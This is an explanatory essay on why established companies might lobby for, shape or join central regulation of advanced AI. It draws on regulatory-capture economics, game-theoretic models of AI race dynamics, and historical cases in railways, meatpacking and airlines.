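# How Established Companies Lobby for, Shape or Join Central Control of Advanced AI

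## What would it mean for established companies to seek central control of AI?

Central control of artificial intelligence (AI) is an arrangement in which one body, public, private or mixed, decides who may build or release the most capable AI systems, and how fast. The idea draws on older regimes for aircraft, stockbrokers and atomic energy. In 2026 the companies that build those systems began to include it in their public positions. Axios's *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published their views on how governments should regulate the most powerful models within a five-week period that summer. The largest developers were still asking for more oversight in December, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

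Companies don't usually ask for limits on their own products. One conjecture that may explain why some do is that, as AI grows more powerful, incumbents (companies with an established market position to lose) will lobby for central governing bodies or merge into them, and that these bodies will slow radical change and preserve the incumbents' position.

### Three claims that can come apart

That sentence contains three claims: incumbents will favour a central regime, the regime will slow radical technological change, and it will preserve the incumbents' market position. Lobbying records and public statements can help test the first claim but provide little evidence about the other two. Testing those requires a comparison with what would have happened without the regime.

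The three can easily occur separately. A licensing system might protect incumbents by shutting out newcomers, yet leave the licence holders racing each other as fast as before. A government that took over all advanced development might slow it a great deal, but the companies it absorbed would lose the position they had hoped to protect. Companies may also profit from a rule they never asked for. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) discuss the economist W. Kip Viscusi's observation that large firms stopped pressing for changes to American limits on workplace cotton dust once they complied with them, presumably because the cost of compliance kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia or public support for the rule could also explain why the firms stopped.

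"Slow" can also mean several things. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), a central regulator could hold back the speed of AI development, the usefulness of AI products, and their spread through society. For example, a rule that a licensed lawyer must check every AI-drafted contract would not restrict AI laboratories, but it would keep much of the technology out of legal work. Companies may slow development even without a central regime. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company was already "pacing" its progress, which sometimes meant not training a model, as reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Pacing here means slowing gains in capability, without halting development, so that safety work can keep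 up.

### Two kinds of incumbent

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models of the day, among them Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their lead is valuable but short-lived. Ball put improvements in algorithmic efficiency at about 400% a year, on top of falling prices for computing power, and concluded that a capability which is expensive today will cost roughly a tenth as much within twelve months. A frontier developer therefore stands to lose the short period in which only it can sell the best model, before cheaper rivals arrive. A general slowdown would hurt it too, because it has paid for data centres that are profitable only if customers keep buying better models. It would benefit most from a regime that delayed the companies behind it more than itself.

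Established companies in sectors that AI threatens stand to lose customers, fees and the scarcity value of their licences and expertise. Ball names schools and universities, health care, financial services, lawyers, media companies and other professional services, which together include some of the most powerful interest groups in American politics. Any delay helps these companies, and it matters little to them which AI developer is ahead at the time.

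Ball worried that a central regulator would give all these groups a "legal chokepoint" where each could press for limits on the products that compete with it. He considered this danger separate from lobbying by the technology industry, which he said had rarely sought regulation as a barrier to competitors in recent decades. He was writing in April 2025, more than a year before the heads of the three leading developers set out their plans, and was arguing for an alternative to a central regulator, so he may have drawn a sharper contrast between the technology industry and these groups than exists now.

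Frontier AI developers and established companies threatened by AI could work together to create an agency but disagree about what it should do. A frontier developer wants a regulator that clears its models for sale, while a threatened hospital chain or law firm wants one that restricts what a cleared model may do.

### From voluntary accord to single project

Central regimes differ mainly in who makes the final decisions, and under a voluntary accord each company makes its own. On 29 September 2026 leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed such an accord with President Donald Trump. They promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an external auditor and a board committee to receive the reports. The text contains no penalties and doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, according to NDTV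 Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). The companies have since agreed to hire the auditor by the end of 2026 and aim to have the board committee meet by the end of January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The accord is hardly central control, since each signatory judges its own compliance, but it can be counted as the weakest form because the signatories accepted that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law.

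An accord also binds only those who sign it. In November 2026, six governments and ten AI companies joined a similar pledge, the Paris call for AI safety and security, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

With a standards body, the decision moves to an organisation, often funded by the industry, that writes rules for its members and checks that they follow them. The usual model is FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms. Demis Hassabis, who stepped down from running Google's AI work in August 2026 and still chairs Google DeepMind, has proposed a version that industry would fund and the federal government would oversee, giving officials some say in the outcome. Without that oversight, the members would decide. Under Ball's own scheme, the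 government would authorise several private certifiers, and developers could choose among them or stay out. That scheme falls outside the range because no single body would control the frontier.

Under licensing, a developer needs a government agency's permission before it builds or releases a model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. He wants the new agency to have the power to block releases from its first day.

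A single project goes further and replaces competing developers with one effort, led by a government or owned jointly by several parties. In the scenario of *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a government takes direct control of all work on artificial general intelligence (AI that can compete with humans in every cognitive domain), so officials decide what gets built as well as what gets released. Such a project could also be meant to speed up development. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence first. Companies could also remain as partners. One of the four institutions in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) is a US-led partnership of allied governments and private firms. Part of the case for it is that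 a private company lacks the legitimacy to make decisions that could affect all of humanity.

Under an international authority, either the member states decide together or the leading state decides. Altman has proposed a US-led forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The forum would certify countries and companies, and use access to models and markets as leverage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) covers a more drastic option, an international monopoly on advanced AI research like the one the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946, would have created for atomic energy. This option faces some of the obstacles that international control of atomic energy has long faced. A joint global project would need perhaps unprecedented coordination between states. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) acknowledges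 the drawback that a successful project could become powerful relative to any one state.

### Oppose, shape, seek or merge

A company that expects one of these regimes can try to stop it. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest AI companies for a narrow class of advanced models. Large parts of the technology industry fought it, according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, and an OpenAI executive argued that the bill might slow progress.

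When a rule looks unavoidable, a company often does better to shape it than to oppose it. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes California's 2018 consumer privacy law, which legislators hurried through to head off a ballot initiative funded by a wealthy property developer. Industry groups worked on the law's definitions and exemptions rather than trying to kill it, and the result imposed costs on everyone that the largest companies could most easily absorb.

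A company seeks a regime when it asks for one before anyone has imposed it, as Amodei has done with his aviation-style agency. A company merges when it becomes part of the body that governs. The nearest example in AI is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to launch around the turn of the year without government oversight, as The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported. Its standards would cover how companies test models before release, how they report safety incidents and who qualifies as an outside auditor. The three companies would merge only their rule-making and would still compete to build models. Merging their development work too would create a single project.

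Companies move between these strategies. OpenAI opposed the Californian bill, and two years later it wanted an international certifier. The planned standards authority is a fallback from a stronger proposal. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted a body with federal oversight, and planned their own when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

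### What counts as capture

Axios reported that critics of these plans fear regulatory capture. They worry that rules meant to make AI safer could entrench the biggest companies, which already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that a complicated certification process demands. The economist Dal Bó's *Regulatory Capture* (2006), in a passage that Dickinson quotes, defines the term broadly as the process by which special interests affect any kind of state intervention, and narrowly as the process by which regulated monopolies come to manipulate the agencies that are supposed to control them. The broad definition covers almost any successful lobbying, including lobbying that improves a rule. For AI, the useful meaning lies between these two, where companies shape rules or regulators to serve the industry at the public's expense.

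An industry can seek central control by getting a regulator created or by bending an existing one to its interests. George Stigler's 1971 theory that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" describes the first route. Carpenter and Moss reprint a letter with the classic advice on the second. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney urged a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public demand for supervision while supervising very little, and that it would favor the railroads more as it aged. Carpenter and Moss caution, as many who quote the letter do not, that it records the prediction of one man with a stake in the matter and does not prove that the commission behaved as he expected.

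People often call it strong capture when an industry obtains a regulator and weak capture when it bends an existing one. Carpenter and Moss instead use the terms to measure harm. They call capture strong when the public would be better off with no rule at all, or with a wholly new rule and agency, and weak when the rule still does net good despite the industry's influence. An agency that an industry asked for may therefore do more good than harm, while one it bent may be worse than nothing. Dickinson, a critic of such legislation, grants that California's privacy law meaningfully expanded users' rights, so under Carpenter and Moss's definition the law is a case of weak capture if those gains outweigh the costs he describes.

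Carpenter and Moss also set a demanding standard for proving capture. Anyone who alleges it should define the public interest, show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's, and show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively to bring it about. By this standard, the advantage that large developers would gain from certification is a reason for suspicion but not proof of capture.

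The suspicion is hard to settle for frontier AI because regulators depend on the companies for knowledge. In Chalfant (2026), *Debatable*, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security argues that governments are so far behind in expertise that rules written without the industry would fail or do harm. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project answers that AI companies should be subject to regulation, not write it. Both can be right, in which case the meetings that make a rule workable also give companies a chance to influence it in their favor.

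### Three readings of the companies' motives

Some observers see established companies' calls for regulation as bids for protection from competition. The economist Bruce Yandle called alliances between businesses that profit from a rule and people who support it on moral grounds "bootleggers and Baptists", after the illegal liquor sellers who profited from the Sunday sales bans that Baptists supported. As the R Street Institute explains, the rules such alliances produce tend to burden smaller firms and would-be entrants most, and an incumbent that supports the rules gains by raising its rivals' costs, whether or not it shares the advocates' concerns.

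Others accept the companies' stated reasons. Each developer may want to slow down and spend more on safety but be unable to do so alone, because competitors would overtake it. In that case, developers could do so only under a common authority.

Other sceptics doubt that the industry wants binding rules at all. They give less weight to the published plans than to the campaign against SB 1047 and the money AI companies now spend on politics. In their view, a voluntary accord is useful to its signatories mainly because it can substitute for a law.

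## How can a company gain from rules that cost it money?

A rule can leave a company richer, even after the cost of complying, if it costs competitors more or if it stops every company from doing something that harms them all. Economists have mostly studied the first case as a danger to customers. AI developers who ask for a common slowdown say they are in the second case.

### What an industry can get from the state

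Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) listed four things that an industry may seek from government. The most obvious is money. American airlines had collected $1.5 billion in air mail subsidies by 1968, some of it without carrying any mail. The second is control over who can enter the industry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated the airlines, had not let a single new trunk line start since its creation in 1938. The third is rules against substitutes, such as butter producers would like against margarine. The fourth is price fixing. For example, the state banned interest on demand deposits, which spared banks from competing for most customers' money.

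Stigler thought that an industry with political power would usually prefer control of entry to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who then share it. His example was oil import quotas, which cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have been just as satisfied with $2.5 billion in cash, but existing refiners would have had to split that cash with every new refinery. In frontier AI, a licensing system would control entry, and limits on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, would restrict a substitute for the frontier developers' products.

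An industry can use the state against a substitute, as railroads did when trucks began to take their freight. They fought back partly through state limits on truck weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck only 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but 14,000 pounds if it served just one. Stigler compared the limits in 48 states in the early 1930s and found that they were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads carried freight over longer distances, on which trucks competed less, and where roads were better. These three factors together explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. The result fits his theory, though a legislature that cared only about protecting its roads would also have allowed heavier trucks on better ones.

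Voters put up with such rules because each voter loses too little to bother to learn about them. The industry has a great deal at stake, and it can offer a political party votes and campaign money. A politician who refuses such rules to ten industries makes ten well-funded opponents and earns little gratitude from voters.

Stigler's evidence was weaker than his argument. He tested whether larger and more urban occupations won licensing laws earlier, but more than half of the links he looked for were not statistically significant. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, judged the economists' version of capture theory the most promising available, but found significant weaknesses in both the theory and the research behind it.

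The theory doesn't explain why an industry gets less than everything it wants. In 1976 the economist Sam Peltzman answered that politicians have to balance the industry's interests against those of voters. Yandle writes in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that no interest group can get its way completely, so regulators serve at least part of the public interest.

Suppose a politician can set the price an industry charges. A small rise above the competitive price brings the companies a large gain and costs each voter little. As the price approaches the one a monopolist would choose, each further rise adds less to profits, until it adds nothing, while voters keep losing. So the politician does best by choosing a price between the competitive and monopoly prices. Companies in fierce competition therefore have the most to gain from regulation, and a company that already charges monopoly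 prices may have to lower them. If Ball is right that a new AI capability loses most of its price within a year, frontier developers have a lot to gain from regulation.

### Raising rivals' costs

A rule may help some companies in an industry at the expense of others. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares two ways for a large company to hurt smaller ones. It can sell below cost until they give up, but it then loses money before it gains any, and loses it faster than they do because it sells more. Or it can raise their costs, which may not require it to give up profit first. A mandatory product standard, for example, might exclude rivals at almost no cost to the large company.

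Suppose a market leader sells $50 million a year and keeps 30% as profit, while its rival sells $10 million and keeps 15%. The leader earns $15 million and the rival $1.5 million. A regulator then requires every company to pass a safety audit that costs $2 million regardless of size. The rival can't cover this from its profit, so it leaves the market. If 80% of its sales move to the leader, the leader sells $8 million more and earns another $2.4 million. After paying for its own audit, the leader is $0.4 million better off.

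| | Leader's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 15.0 | 1.5 |
| Audit costing each company 2 | 15.4 | 0 (leaves) |
| Charge of 5% of sales | 12.5 | 1.0 |

The leader gains from the audit when:

leader's margin × share of the rival's sales that moves to the leader × rival's sales > fixed cost

In the example, 0.30 × 0.80 × 10 = 2.4, which is more than the cost of 2. If only half of the rival's sales moved to the leader, the leader would earn 1.5 more but lose 0.5 overall.

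The audit must also cost more than the rival earns, or the rival will stay. The leader therefore gains only if the audit costs between 1.5 and 2.4, which is a narrow range for a lobbyist to aim for. But the leader pays for its audit once, however many small companies the rule removes. Removing two rivals like this one would bring in 4.8 for the same cost of 2, not counting any gain from companies that the audit deters from starting. However, a young company whose investors expect large profits later may pay the 2, accept the loss and stay.

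A charge of 5% of sales has the opposite effect. The rival pays 0.5, still earns 1.0 and stays in business, so the leader gains no customers for the 2.5 it pays. An AI company looking for protection would do better to ask for audits, security teams and certification than for a levy on revenue, because the costs of those requirements don't shrink in proportion to a developer's size.

*Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) proves a more general version of the same point. A company can profit from a rise in everyone's fixed costs even if its own costs rise as much as its rivals' or more. It can even drive out a rival that is somewhat more efficient. Raising variable costs, which grow with output, typically isn't profitable unless it hurts the rivals more than the company itself. Hviid and Olczak add that the cost of complying with regulation is usually fixed.

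This result depends on how profits change as companies leave. In most standard models of competition among a few companies, each departure raises the survivors' profits by more than the one before. For example, in a textbook model where companies choose how much to produce, each might earn 5.76 before fixed costs if there are four companies, 9 if there are three and 16 if there are two. If each has fixed costs of 6, the market supports three companies, and each makes a profit of 3. If a rule raises fixed costs to 9, one company leaves because it would make no profit by staying. The other two then make 7 each, more than double their earlier profit, even though their fixed costs have risen by half.

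The company that pushed for the rule will probably be among those that stay in the market, since a company planning to leave would have had no reason to push for it. Hviid and Olczak therefore warn regulators that a company that appears to argue against its own interest may be trying to reduce the number of competitors.

A leader can gain even if no rival leaves. Salop and Scheffman model a dominant company surrounded by many small ones. When a rule raises the small companies' cost of producing one more unit, they produce less and the market price goes up. If the leader keeps its output unchanged, the price rises by:

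small companies' extra cost per unit ÷ (1 + D ÷ (S × r))

D is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1%, S is the percentage by which the small companies expand their output, and r is the small companies' share of the market. If D is 0.5, S is 2 and r is 0.5, a rule that adds 3 to the small companies' unit cost raises the price by 2. The leader gains if its own average cost rises by less than 2. The strategy therefore works best when customers have few alternatives to the product. It also works when the leader uses a different method of production from the small companies. Salop and Scheffman cite an American case in which an industry-wide wage contract raised costs more for small companies that relied on labour than for large ones that relied on machinery.

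### The race and the enforcer

A company may also want a rule that costs every competitor the same and drives none of them out of the market. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, must each decide whether to race or slow down. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose companies A and B each choose whether to race or slow down. If B slows, A's payoff is 5 for racing and 4 for slowing. If B races, A's payoff is 2 for racing and 0 for slowing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same goes for B, so both race and get 2, although each would get 4 if both slowed. *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a 2025 paper, describes AI development this way, with each company better off accelerating whatever its competitors do.

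A promise to slow down doesn't change the payoffs, because each developer can still get 5 by breaking it. But if an outside body took more than 2 from any developer that raced, slowing down would be the best choice for both, and neither would have to pay the penalty. Each therefore has a selfish reason to support a penalty on itself, as long as the other faces it too.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI laboratories made a similar argument in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). They said that competitive pressure prevented any laboratory from slowing down alone. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) calls this a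 prisoner's dilemma.

A single company might achieve little by acting alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories during the period in which AI goes from automating the engineering of AI systems to surpassing human scientists in every field. When the laboratories race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule on the share of computing power each spends on research lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%. If one laboratory follows the rule alone, its rivals slow down only a little and the chance falls to 57%, a reduction about 27% as large as under the common rule.

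The 75% and the 18 months are assumptions that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the comparison is more informative than the absolute figures. His model also suggests that the September 2026 accord will not slow the race, because the accord's audits leave each company free to choose its own speed. Laboratories in the model respond to becoming safer by racing faster.

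Real companies can punish a rival that speeds up, but his laboratories can't, because each chooses one pace and keeps to it. Suppose that A and B play the game above repeatedly, and that each slows until the other races, then races in every later round. A developer that cheats gets 5 once and 2 in every later round, instead of 4 each time. Slowing is then the better choice for any developer that values the next round at least a third as much as the present one. If a developer can race in secret for two rounds before the other notices, slowing is better only if it values the next round at least about 58% as much as the present one.

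*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a richer version, in which two profit-seeking companies can change speed at any moment. Safety advances at a steady rate, and the further capability gets ahead of it, the greater the risk of a disaster that ends both companies' profits. The companies race when the danger is low and hold back without an enforcer when it is high. In a middle range, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects of the other. Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for longer. If the danger is high and both companies recognise it, a body that can inspect laboratories may therefore be enough to sustain restraint. The case for a body that can also punish is stronger when the companies think the danger is small, or when the public would suffer losses that the companies don't take into account.

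The table of payoffs also fits a cartel whose members are tempted to cheat, with "cut prices" in place of "race" and "keep prices high" in place of "slow". A cartel's extra profit comes from its customers, while a safety agreement's comes from reducing the risk of a disaster that would ruin the companies along with everyone else. One agreement can raise profits in both ways, because a slowdown that makes AI safer also delays better products. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), subscribers who sued four AI companies in September 2026 objected to an alleged agreement to slow down, but not to any company slowing down on its own.

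### Bootleggers and Baptists

Yandle's idea that sincere and selfish people end up supporting the same rule grew out of his work at the Council on Wage and Price Stability, an American government office he joined in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He expected companies to welcome his attempts to remove costly rules, but some were afraid he would succeed. He concluded in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that industry wants protection from competition, technological change and losses.

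Yandle later argued that lasting social regulation needs both groups. The Baptists give politicians a reason they can state in public, and the bootleggers contribute money. The bootleggers can also count on the Baptists to check that the authorities enforce the law.

The two groups want different things from the details of a rule. Bootleggers gained from the ban on Sunday sales, but they would not have supported a ban on Sunday drinking, because they would have lost customers. In 1977 Congress required every new coal-fired power plant to install expensive exhaust scrubbers, even if the plant burned low-sulphur coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern United States, because the requirement removed much of the advantage of cleaner western coal. Yandle also observes that environmental rules usually set stricter limits for new plants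 than for old ones, which protects existing producers much as a limit on entry would.

A company can be both bootlegger and Baptist, profiting from a rule it also sincerely supports. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* accuses Amodei of using safety to shut out competitors, and compares his proposals to brand-name drug companies writing approval rules so costly that no generic drug could pass them. The accusation is plausible as economics, but it can't settle the question of motive. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% with three laboratories to 53% with two, because each races less hard. A rule that drove one laboratory out could therefore both raise the others' profits and make the world safer.

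Gan's model gives less support to restrictions on open models. If every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Real publication falls well short of that because it is late and incomplete, and it also helps foreign rivals.

A company can make the same public statement whether it wants safety or protection from competitors, so the details of its proposal are better evidence of its motive than the reasons it gives. A company that cares only about safety should accept an alternative that reduces the danger as much without shutting out competitors, while one that wants protection would resist it. But a company might also reject the alternative because it sincerely thinks it would work less well.

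*Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018) applies the theory of the same name to its author's experience in several American administrations. It finds alliances between moral and self-interested supporters of regulation everywhere, but reports that the winning moral arguments differ dramatically between administrations. A rule can still do good when some of its supporters are selfish. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) accepts that evidence of political distortion is overwhelming, but rejects the conclusion that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses.

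### When incumbents lose

Some rules that restrict an industry don't help its leaders. Liability, the duty to pay for harm that a product causes, tends to grow with sales, so it resembles the 5% charge more than the fixed audit. It can even favour small rivals. A company with assets of 2 can't pay damages of 50, so it has less to fear from a lawsuit than a leader that could pay in full. Yandle gives a further reason for companies to prefer statutes to lawsuits. Before federal environmental law, polluters faced unpredictable judges who sometimes shut them down, and an industry that sold nationwide could not use such rulings to form a cartel.

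Price control can take back what a leader gains from excluding rivals. If a regulator held the leader in the example to a margin of 20%, its profit before paying for the audit would drop from 15 to 10. It would then gain only 1.6 from driving out the rival, less than the audit costs. Peltzman's reasoning suggests that such a limit becomes more likely as exclusion succeeds, because voters who face higher prices and fewer sellers have more reason to demand one.

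Regulators can also scale a rule to the size of the company. If they exempt the rival from the audit, the leader pays 2 and wins no customers. Politics often favors such exemptions because small companies have more influence over governments than over markets. Stigler notes that when the United States handed out oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use and the largest 3.8%. In AI, a compute threshold, which applies a rule only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation, can also spare small developers. A frontier developer that supports such a threshold gives up the chance to exclude small developers, though the threshold may still burden the companies just behind it.

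A regulator may also come to serve other interests. Stigler observed that once an industry's decisions become political, powerful outsiders get a say in them. For example, railroads struggled to close unprofitable lines, and television channels went to small communities where they earned less. An AI agency would give the same opportunity to the industries Ball listed, whose services new AI products would replace. Regulatory procedures also add costs. One study that Stigler cites found that federal reviews made natural gas sold across state lines 5 to 6% more expensive than gas sold within a state.

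Rules that protect a company can hold it back when technology changes. Companies generally seek rules that suit the methods and prices they expect, and AI developers' methods change faster than most. AT&T held a protected monopoly over most American telephone service for decades, until microwave links, computers and satellites overtook its wires. Yandle describes how the rules that shielded its old business also kept it out of a new field that telephone companies' own inventions had helped to create, and that eventually offered more growth and profit.

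## What happened when earlier industries asked to be regulated?

Economic theory explains how a company could profit from a rule that costs it money. In *Playing the Defense*, a history of American meat inspection, Newman (2024) uses much the same test for capture as Carpenter and Moss. The industry must have sought the benefit, and the law must then have delivered it at the public's expense. Historians often have good evidence for one condition but little for the other, so they still argue about most of the cases below.

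### Railways

In the 1870s, American railways that served the same cities kept cutting their prices to win freight. They formed pools, which shared out the traffic to end the price war, but members cheated. Many managers wanted the government to police the pools. A passage from the period, quoted in the Mises Institute's *The Progressive Era*, reports that managers generally thought the only practicable remedy for unfair pricing was "a confederation of the railroads under governmental sanction and control". The Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 gave them a federal regulator, the Interstate Commerce Commission, but outlawed pools.

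Most historians once held that farmers and other shippers had demanded federal regulation of the railways as protection from monopoly, and that the railways had fought it. In 1965 Gabriel Kolko argued nearly the reverse, in a book since reissued as *Railroads and Regulations, 1877-1916* (Kolko, 2015). According to Harbeson (1967), Kolko saw the railways as the most important advocates of federal regulation. In his account, they wanted stable rates and profits, and they preferred a federal regulator to the states, which they found punitive and harder to influence. Kolko conceded that the railways did not start the movement and that no law could pass without shippers' support, but he argued that shippers disagreed among themselves and that the railways could always find some who would back the bill they favoured.

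One weakness of this account is that the railways could welcome one kind of commission and fear another. Econlib's *Gabriel Kolko's "Political Capitalism"* criticises Kolko for making little of the difference between a commission that merely publicised complaints and one that could set rates. The Commission of 1887 was closer to the first kind. According to the Cato Institute (2015), it could not suspend a rate while investigating it, and the federal courts kept rejecting its attempts to do more. Econlib adds that once railways crossed the continent, their owners wanted one consistent national rule and would accept stricter regulation to get it.

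The railways probably did best under regulation after the Elkins Act of 1903, which banned rebates, the secret discounts that large shippers extracted from them. Harbeson accepts that earnings rose once the discounts stopped. But he points out that nobody had shown that published rates rose significantly or that earnings were unreasonable, even though the courts had by then left the Commission with little control over rates.

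In 1906 the Hepburn Act gave the Interstate Commerce Commission effective control of railway rates. As wages and prices rose, the railways applied for general rate increases several times between 1910 and 1917. The Commission refused the first two requests in 1911 and granted only part of several later ones. The historian Albro Martin argued in *Enterprise Denied* (1971) that these refusals deprived the railways of the money they needed to invest and began their long decline. At the end of 1917 the federal government took over running the railways for the war. Reason's *Back on Track* (1992), which recounts Martin's argument, says that car shortages, worn track and poor earnings were warning signs for decades, but that Congress substantially deregulated the railways only after seven of them in the Northeast had gone bankrupt.

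Kolko writes mostly about what the railways wanted and Martin about what they got, so both could be largely right. Martin's argument is harder to prove, because cars and trucks would have taken much of the railways' business under any regulator. Still, the Commission in 1911 was nothing like the friendly regulator Richard Olney had predicted in 1892.

### Meat inspection

Three Chicago companies, Armour, Swift and Morris, dominated American meatpacking in the 1880s. Critics called them the Beef Trust. Refrigerated railcars let them slaughter cattle in Chicago and sell the beef in distant cities, so local slaughterhouses lost their trade. *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (Libecap 1991) traces the first inspection law partly to those slaughterhouses and to farmers who sold cattle to the big packers.

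The packers came to want inspection because Germany and other European countries, citing disease, shut out American pork between 1879 and 1881. American meat exports fell from $134 million in 1881 to $69 million a year later. In 1884 a lobbyist for the packers proposed voluntary inspection of exports at their own expense, but by 1890 they wanted taxpayers to pay. Armour's lobbyist also persuaded Congress to move the inspection from the ports to the packers' plants in Chicago. A broader act followed in 1891, and Newman finds that the government spent most of its inspection money on the larger companies. Those companies could charge slightly more for meat with a federal stamp, but inspectors could condemn their diseased animals, a loss that uninspected rivals avoided.

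In February 1906 Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* described filthy conditions in the Chicago meatpacking plants, and meat sales sank. Senator Albert Beveridge then wrote a bill that required inspection of all meat sold across state lines, let the Department of Agriculture set sanitary standards, and made the packers pay. The packers fought it in the House. Thomas Wilson of Morris & Co. told a committee that they would accept as many inspectors as the government liked, "provided we do not have to pay for them". He also complained that smaller companies had a "tremendous advantage" because nobody condemned their animals, and he wanted Congress to remove it. The final act kept the mandatory inspection and sanitary standards but charged the cost to taxpayers. Newman shows that the packers mainly rewrote a bill that others had proposed against them, whereas Kolko had portrayed them as champions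 of the law. Both have a low opinion of the law's effects.

Newman's evidence on the law's effects is weaker. He reports that the number of packers selling across state lines fell from 923 in 1906 to 300 in 1910, and that Armour's profits rose from 6% of its net worth to more than 9%. He concludes that the law drove smaller companies out of business. But Farrington's *The Need of State and Municipal Meat Inspection to Supplement Federal Inspection*, a government circular based on his 1908 talk, reports that the number of plants under federal inspection rose from 163 to 708 in the law's first year. Another Mises Institute page, equally hostile to the law, counts 1,080 meatpacking firms in total in 1899 and 1,641 in 1909.

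These figures may fit together if many small packers stopped selling across state lines and carried on locally. The law exempted retail butchers and could not cover meat that stayed within a state. Farrington estimated that local butchers killed about five million of the 14.5 million cattle disposed of in the United States in 1907, all without federal inspection. A butcher at one such slaughterhouse said that men worked there because they feared federal inspectors would condemn sick cattle. Farrington was a senior official of the inspection bureau arguing for more inspection, so his descriptions of filth deserve some caution, but he had no obvious reason to misreport how many plants his own bureau inspected. Newman notes that the Department told companies too small to "warrant the expense of an inspector" to stop their interstate trade. The big packers therefore probably faced less competition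 in the national market, and many of the small ones probably survived outside it.

Scholars also disagree about whether the public lost. Newman cites an industry estimate that the law added three to five cents a pound to the price of meat. In *Arresting Contagion*, Alan Olmstead and Paul Rhode credit the same bureau with eradicating devastating animal diseases and improving human health. Lamoreaux and Coclanis (2019), in *Roundtable Review*, call their account "unabashedly upbeat". Newman grants that federal regulation improved the quality of meat, but thinks that home freezers and slaughterhouses nearer the farms would have reduced the danger without it. If Olmstead and Rhode are right, the packers' influence on the law was at most what Carpenter and Moss call weak capture, because the public still benefited overall.

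The packers' advantage lasted a little more than a decade. Their share of federally inspected slaughter rose from 60% in 1908 to 69% in 1919. Cattle ranchers and grocers then pressed the government into an antitrust settlement that barred the packers from retailing, export demand collapsed after the war, and refrigerated trucks moved slaughtering away from Chicago. By 1929 the packers' share had fallen to 58%.

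### Airlines

The airlines fit the conjecture most closely. According to EBSCO's *Congress Centralizes Regulation of U.S. Commercial Air Traffic*, their trade association campaigned for the Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938, which let a federal board control entry and exit, routes and fares. The Civil Aeronautics Board gave lasting rights to the 16 airlines already flying and refused nearly a hundred petitions for new service over the next four decades. Stigler observed that it let in no new trunk line.

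Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, estimated that the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) let airlines charge passengers as much as 50 to 100% more on domestic routes than they could have charged without it. Airlines that flew only within a large state such as California were outside the Board's control and charged far less, which gave economists a good comparison. Congress's auditors at GAO extended a similar study in 1977 and reached the conclusion stated in their report's title, *Lower Airline Costs per Passenger Are Possible in the United States*.

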